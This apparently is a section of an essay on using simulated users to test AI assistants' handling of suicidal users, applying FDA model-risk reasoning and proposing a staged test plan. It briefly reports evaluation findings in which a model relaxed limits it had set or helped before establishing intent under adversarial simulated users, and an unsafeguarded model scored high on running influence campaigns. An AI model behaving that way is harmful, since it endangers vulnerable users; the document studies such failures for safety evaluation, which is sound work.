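The most obvious arguments for simulated users are cost and speed. VERA-MH's 200 conversations cost about $220, whereas a team has to screen at least 1,500 adults to find 299 with recent suicidal thoughts. Speed may matter even more. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and announced its successor ten weeks later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). If a study had begun on the release date, recruited for a month and followed participants for another, it would have finished about a week before a newer model replaced the one it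 tested.

A team can also run the same simulated persona against every version of the assistant, whereas a real participant who has seen the referral once will look for it the next time. No one is hurt if the assistant writes something cruel, and the team can generate a thousand conversations with the kind of user who, by OpenAI's estimate, makes up 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly active users.

Some social scientists go further and want to use simulated participants to study people in general. Hullman and colleagues review their arguments. Argyle and colleagues (2023) asked people to distinguish a language model's texts from human ones, and supporters treat failure to do so as evidence that a simulation is valid. Dillion and colleagues (2023) point out that simulated respondents don't get tired, so they can answer longer questionnaires. Others hope to use simulations to study small minorities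 and other groups that are hard to recruit.

The best evidence for using simulated users comes from Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,000 people in depth and used the interviews to simulate each of them. The simulations reproduced people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. That is impressive, but the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80% of them, the simulations get 68% right. The method also required a long interview with every person, and a survey answer is much easier to predict than a phone call to a helpline.

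Critics' first objection is that language models make members of a demographic group look more alike than they are, as Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson argued in 2025. Kuric and colleagues saw something similar when nearly every simulated person clicked on the same element of a page. Better personas or further training might restore the variety, but in the study by Seshadri and colleagues, an adjustment that made simulated Indian users more accurate made simulated Kenyan users less accurate. A team can discover this only by testing real people from both groups, which makes it difficult to check simulations of people who are hard to recruit.

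Another objection is that AI stand-ins for participants can leave researchers believing they understand people better than they do, as Molly Crockett and Lisa Messeri have warned.

Supporters reply, reasonably, that tests with people mislead too. Healthy volunteers act out a crisis they have never had, and some online participants paste in answers from a chatbot. For many products, the realistic alternative to a simulation is no test at all, and that is the right comparison to make. It justifies using simulated users to look for faults that nobody would otherwise have looked for, but it doesn't justify claims about how real users behave. A team that has run no test knows it has no failure rate to report, whereas a team with ten thousand clean simulations could publicize that result as if it measured failures with real users.

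Simulated users also have nothing at stake, so they can agree to call a helpline without worrying about the police or their parents. The same is true of paid participants who act out a scenario, so neither group is suitable for measuring whether people would call.

Simulation is ethically appealing because it spares vulnerable participants. But if it misses a failure, the first people to encounter that failure will be users in a real crisis, without the informed consent and on-call clinician that protect participants in a well-run study. Simulation therefore reduces harm overall only where it finds the failures that human participants would have found.

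Hullman and colleagues describe a compromise called simulate-then-validate, in which researchers use simulations to explore designs and then test the promising ones on people. Replacing people altogether works only if a model's accuracy in one setting carries over to another. For conversations about suicide, nobody has yet published a matched comparison of simulated and real users, so there is no published measure of accuracy to extend to new settings.

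### How much evidence a simulation needs

Medical device makers already use simulations in place of some physical tests, for example to estimate whether a metal implant will crack under load. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends how to judge whether such models are credible. It builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.

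The central idea is model risk, the possibility that a simulation leads to a wrong decision that harms someone. It has two parts. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the simulation compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence for the model has to be. Pras Pathmanathan explained in FDA's webinar of the same name (2024) that influence might be low if a company also has animal data, but high if the simulation is its only source of information. Consequences range from a minor inconvenience to a patient's death.

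FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) extends these ideas to AI models that inform decisions about drugs. It gives two invented examples. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants may go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. The model's influence and the consequence of a mistake are both high, so the model risk is high. In the other, an AI model checks images of vials to see whether they contain the right amount of a drug. A mistake could again be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, which lowers the model's influence and reduces the risk to medium.

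The vial example suggests that a team with a simulation should independently measure a sample of real users. This wouldn't lower the consequence, because FDA assesses it without regard to how anyone uses the model.

Neither document covers language models that play users. The 2023 guidance applies to models built from physical laws or known mechanisms and leaves out machine learning, and the 2025 draft concerns drugs. Applying the rule to simulated users is therefore an extension of FDA's reasoning and not something FDA has recommended. For the crisis referral, it might look like this:

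| Decision | Influence of the simulation | Harm if the decision is wrong | Evidence the simulation needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which faulty reply to repair first | High | Low, because the team only wastes some work | Someone reads the conversations |
| Which two of eight versions to test with people | Medium, because people decide between the two | Low, because the team only loses a good version | A small comparison with real users |
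| Whether to release an update to 1% of users, after a study with people | Low | High | A comparison with real users from each group |
| Whether to release the feature to everyone, with no study of people | High | High | More than any simulator of suicidal users has so far |

Judging by the vial example, a decision that could lead to a death carries at least medium risk even when the simulation has little influence on it.

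FDA also distinguishes two kinds of evidence, verification and validation. Verification checks whether the developers built the model they meant to build, which requires no real-world observations, while validation compares the model with the real world. Clinicians did something close to verification when they checked whether VERA-MH's simulated users showed the intended level of risk. Even if every simulated user had passed, only a comparison with real conversations could show whether real people at that level of risk write such messages.

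The size of the comparison should depend on the risk. In one of Pathmanathan's examples, the scale runs from one test sample to several to a statistically relevant number, and the company chooses its level before collecting data. A team that only wants to narrow down eight versions could compare its simulator with a few dozen real conversations. To decide whether to release, it would need a few hundred, with enough from each group to measure the error for that group separately.

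### One bad conversation and a thousand good ones

A single conversation with a simulated user can show that an assistant has a defect. Suppose the simulated user writes "I've given my dog to my sister, she'll be happier there", and the assistant congratulates them on finding the dog a good home. A clinician can see that a real person might write this message and that the reply misses a possible warning sign of suicide. This is true whatever the simulated user's persona and however typical it was.

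A thousand conversations without a defect are much weaker evidence. By the rule of three, they show that the assistant fails in fewer than 0.3% of conversations with this simulator. To apply that limit to real users, the team has to assume that the simulator produces each kind of message about as often as they do.

Suppose that five of every 100 real users in crisis hint at it only through a practical detail like the dog, and that the assistant misses half of these hints. It then fails 2.5% of users, so a test with 1,000 real users would produce about 25 failures. If the simulator writes such a hint in one conversation out of 2,000, a test with 1,000 simulated users has a 78% chance of producing no failures. Running 10,000 conversations lowers that chance to 8%, so a bigger simulation would probably reveal the defect, but it would still make the defect look a hundred times rarer than it is.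 If the simulator never writes such hints, running more conversations will not reveal the defect.

The asymmetry applies only to defects in the software. If a simulated user ignores the banner, a reader can't confirm that people would ignore it too. A reader also has to confirm each software defect, because judge models make mistakes and some simulated users write things that no person would. The team should also replay the same messages about 20 times to see how often the bad reply recurs, since an assistant that chooses its words partly at random may give it always or hardly ever.

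### Sorting the uses

A team can decide what it may use a simulation for by answering these questions in order and writing down the answers before running anything.

1. What exactly does the team want to claim? FDA considers "Is the device safe?" too broad, and so is "Is the crisis feature safe?"
2. Is the claim about what the assistant does or about what people do?
3. Does the claim say that something can happen, or how often it happens?
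4. What would happen to users if the claim were wrong?
5. What other evidence will the team have when it decides?
6. Has anyone compared this simulator with people like the intended users, on the behaviour in question?

Simulated users are enough for finding defects and for repeating the same checks after every change, because in both cases the team is learning about the assistant and a person can read the conversations that went wrong. For repeat checks, the team has to keep the simulator, its instructions and the judge model fixed. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, changing the simulator alone moved the success rate by almost nine points. With these fixed, a drop in the score is a reason to look for a new fault, though a steady score means only that the known faults have not returned.

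A team that uses simulated users to rank several versions of a product needs to check the results with people on its own product and tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing the versions broadly with simulated users, then asking people to complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easier and harder tasks. The team then reports whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same. Agreement among several simulators makes it less likely that a result depends on one model or prompt, but Zhou and colleagues don't accept it as a substitute for testing with people.

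The smaller set should include more than the two best versions. If people test only two, a simulator that ranks at random will agree with them half the time. With four versions, including one that did badly in the simulation, it will match their full ranking only once in 24 times. Each version also needs enough participants. If the simulation predicts success rates of 60% for one version and 80% for another, testing each with about 79 people gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. As Zhou and colleagues advise, the team should use one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and a different set to test it. Testing it on the same conversations could make it look more accurate than it is.

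The local check eventually goes out of date. FDA's draft guidance on drugs warns that an AI model's performance can change when its inputs start to differ from the data it learned from, so companies have to keep checking it. A simulated user's inputs include the assistant's replies, which change with every update.

Estimating a failure rate requires real users, because the rate depends on how often they behave in each way. Real users are also needed to test any claim about what users notice, understand or do after the conversation, including whether they come to harm weeks later. The same applies to groups that the simulator represents badly or that nobody has compared it with, which currently include people who have told nobody about their suicidal thoughts.

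In these cases, simulation can still help with preparation, such as finding confusing instructions before the first participant arrives. The estimate has to come from real participants, but if there are enough of them, simulation can make it slightly more precise.

### What AI companies do

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, relies on simulated users for its results on long conversations, including those about suicide and child safety. Anthropic's policy experts write each user's persona, goals and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes the user's messages. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

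These tests reveal faults that single-message tests miss. In child safety, the model handled 99.9% of single harmful requests safely, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of the simulated conversations. That 84% rose to 100% with the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app. Anthropic's experts also read transcripts from across the tests and found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, or relaxed a limit it had already set. Developers can act on these findings even if the simulated users were unrealistic. But the simulated users were meant to steer the model towards harm, so the 84% is weak evidence of how often the model fails ordinary users. The figure also has a margin of error of 6 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish it from the previous model's 89%.

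The same document describes a test of how well a version of the model without safeguards could run a malicious influence campaign. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of danger, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated and partly because the test no longer distinguished well between strong models. Reassuring results that depend on how simulated people react should be treated with the same caution.

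Repeated checks catch declines. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the previous models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had become worse in some ways at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It dealt with this largely by changing its app's instructions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes some further decline in the newest model's safeguard scores, but suspects that the rubric is often wrong to mark the model down. Reading the conversations, rather than running more simulations, would settle this.

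OpenAI uses more material from real users. It reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests taken from actual use of its products or written by people hired to provoke failures. Using real requests removes any doubt that people would write them, but the results can't give a failure rate for ordinary users if the company selects requests for difficulty. For example, OpenAI raised GPT-5's score on a set of mental health conversations from 27% to 93% between August and October 2025, but the first score doesn't mean that 73% of distressed users had been getting bad replies.

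OpenAI scored these replies with judge models. It also had experts compare replies to difficult mental health conversations, and reports that the experts found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The expert comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on a judge model. But the automated comparison was between the new GPT-5 and the previous GPT-5, so we can't use the two results to tell how well the judge models agree with the experts.

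The hardest case so far is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol after tests with simulated users showed a decline in its performance on self-harm that online experiments did not. Even if the online experiments included enough people at risk to reveal such a decline, the simulated failures needed to be assessed separately. If clinicians read them and found replies that would endanger a person who wrote the same messages, the model had a real defect, however rarely users encountered it.

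Schmidgall and colleagues at Google have made the most extensive comparison of simulated and real users, but their figures on missed emergencies came only from simulated patients.

### A complete plan for the crisis feature

Suppose an assistant with a billion weekly users already refers people in crisis to a helpline, and the team wants to release a new version of the referral. The new version has a banner, and the assistant's reply should also mention the helpline. The participant numbers come from the calculations in earlier sections.

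| Stage | People | What simulation does | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for defects | Clinicians who read conversations | Produces 10,000 conversations | A confirmed dangerous reply that the team has not fixed |
| Formative test | 45, in three rounds of 15 | Supplies rare faulty replies as transcripts and repeats the search after each repair | A serious problem that remains after the third round |
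| Validation test | 45 new people | Nothing | A serious error that a change to the design could prevent |
| Failure rate | 350 people who disclose suicidal thoughts, or 514 if one of the 350 experiences a failure | Nothing | Two failures, or a second one after the first 350 |
| Mistaken referrals | 6,160 people who are not in crisis, half of whom see the referral | Helps find ordinary messages that trigger it | The data can't rule out a rise in distress from 2% to 3% |
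| Comparison in use | About 2 million users for a week, including some 3,000 at risk | Repeats the search before the start | The data can't rule out a 5-point loss in helpline use |

The search costs about $11,000 at VERA-MH's price per conversation. It has an 86% chance of producing at least one instance of a fault that occurs in one in 5,000 simulated conversations. Clinicians read every conversation that the judge model flags and 300 that it doesn't. If they find nothing serious in the 300, the judge model is missing serious faults in fewer than 1% of the conversations it doesn't flag. The personas should include many people who only hint, and clinicians should check that they do.

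The formative and validation tests each include adults and teenagers with recent suicidal thoughts, as well as people worried about a friend or relative. The team may use the formative conversations to improve its simulator if the participants agree. It sets aside the validation conversations to test the simulator afterwards.

To measure the failure rate, the team has to define a failure before the test starts. Here, a failure means that someone disclosed suicidal thoughts and either got a dangerous reply or saw neither the banner nor a mention of the helpline. Two clinicians decide independently whether a hint counts as a disclosure. Participants who disclose nothing don't count towards the 350, so the team has to recruit more than 350 people. If there are no failures among the 350, the team can claim that the feature fails fewer than 1% of people like them. In the invented chain from the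 first section, the classifier misses 5% of disclosures, so a feature that relied on the banner alone would almost certainly not pass. The assistant also has to mention the helpline in its replies to nearly all the disclosures that the classifier misses.

An unread banner is not a failure under this definition, because far more than 1% of people will leave it unread. The team measures the banner's effect in the last stage, by comparing how many people contact the helpline with the old and new versions. If 60% do so with the old version, each version needs 1,507 people at risk, which takes about a million users. The buttons in the two versions can lead to separate lines, so the helpline can count contacts without identifying anyone. Even a feature that fails 1% of people at risk will fail about 15 of those who get the new version during that week, so the team should be able to switch back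 to the old version within minutes.

Before the last stage, the plan requires between 6,600 and 6,764 people, most of them for the study of mistaken referrals. They take part in only a short online session, which needs an ethics committee's approval and is explained to them afterwards. If a result stops the release and the team changes the assistant's instructions, the team searches for defects again, since new instructions can affect any reply. If the team repairs only the banner, it tests the banner again.

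The failure-rate study also produces several hundred conversations in which real people disclosed suicidal thoughts. If participants agree and fill in a questionnaire beforehand, the team can use these conversations for a matched comparison with simulated users.

A company that replaces its model every ten weeks can't repeat the whole plan each time. If the banner stays the same, the earlier tests of whether people notice and understand it are still useful. The replies are new, so the team should repeat the search with simulated users and then test the new model with 59 people who disclose suicidal thoughts. If none of them experiences a failure, the failure rate is probably below 5%, and the team can begin a staged release with close monitoring. It can't claim a rate below 1% again until another 350 people have tested the new model.
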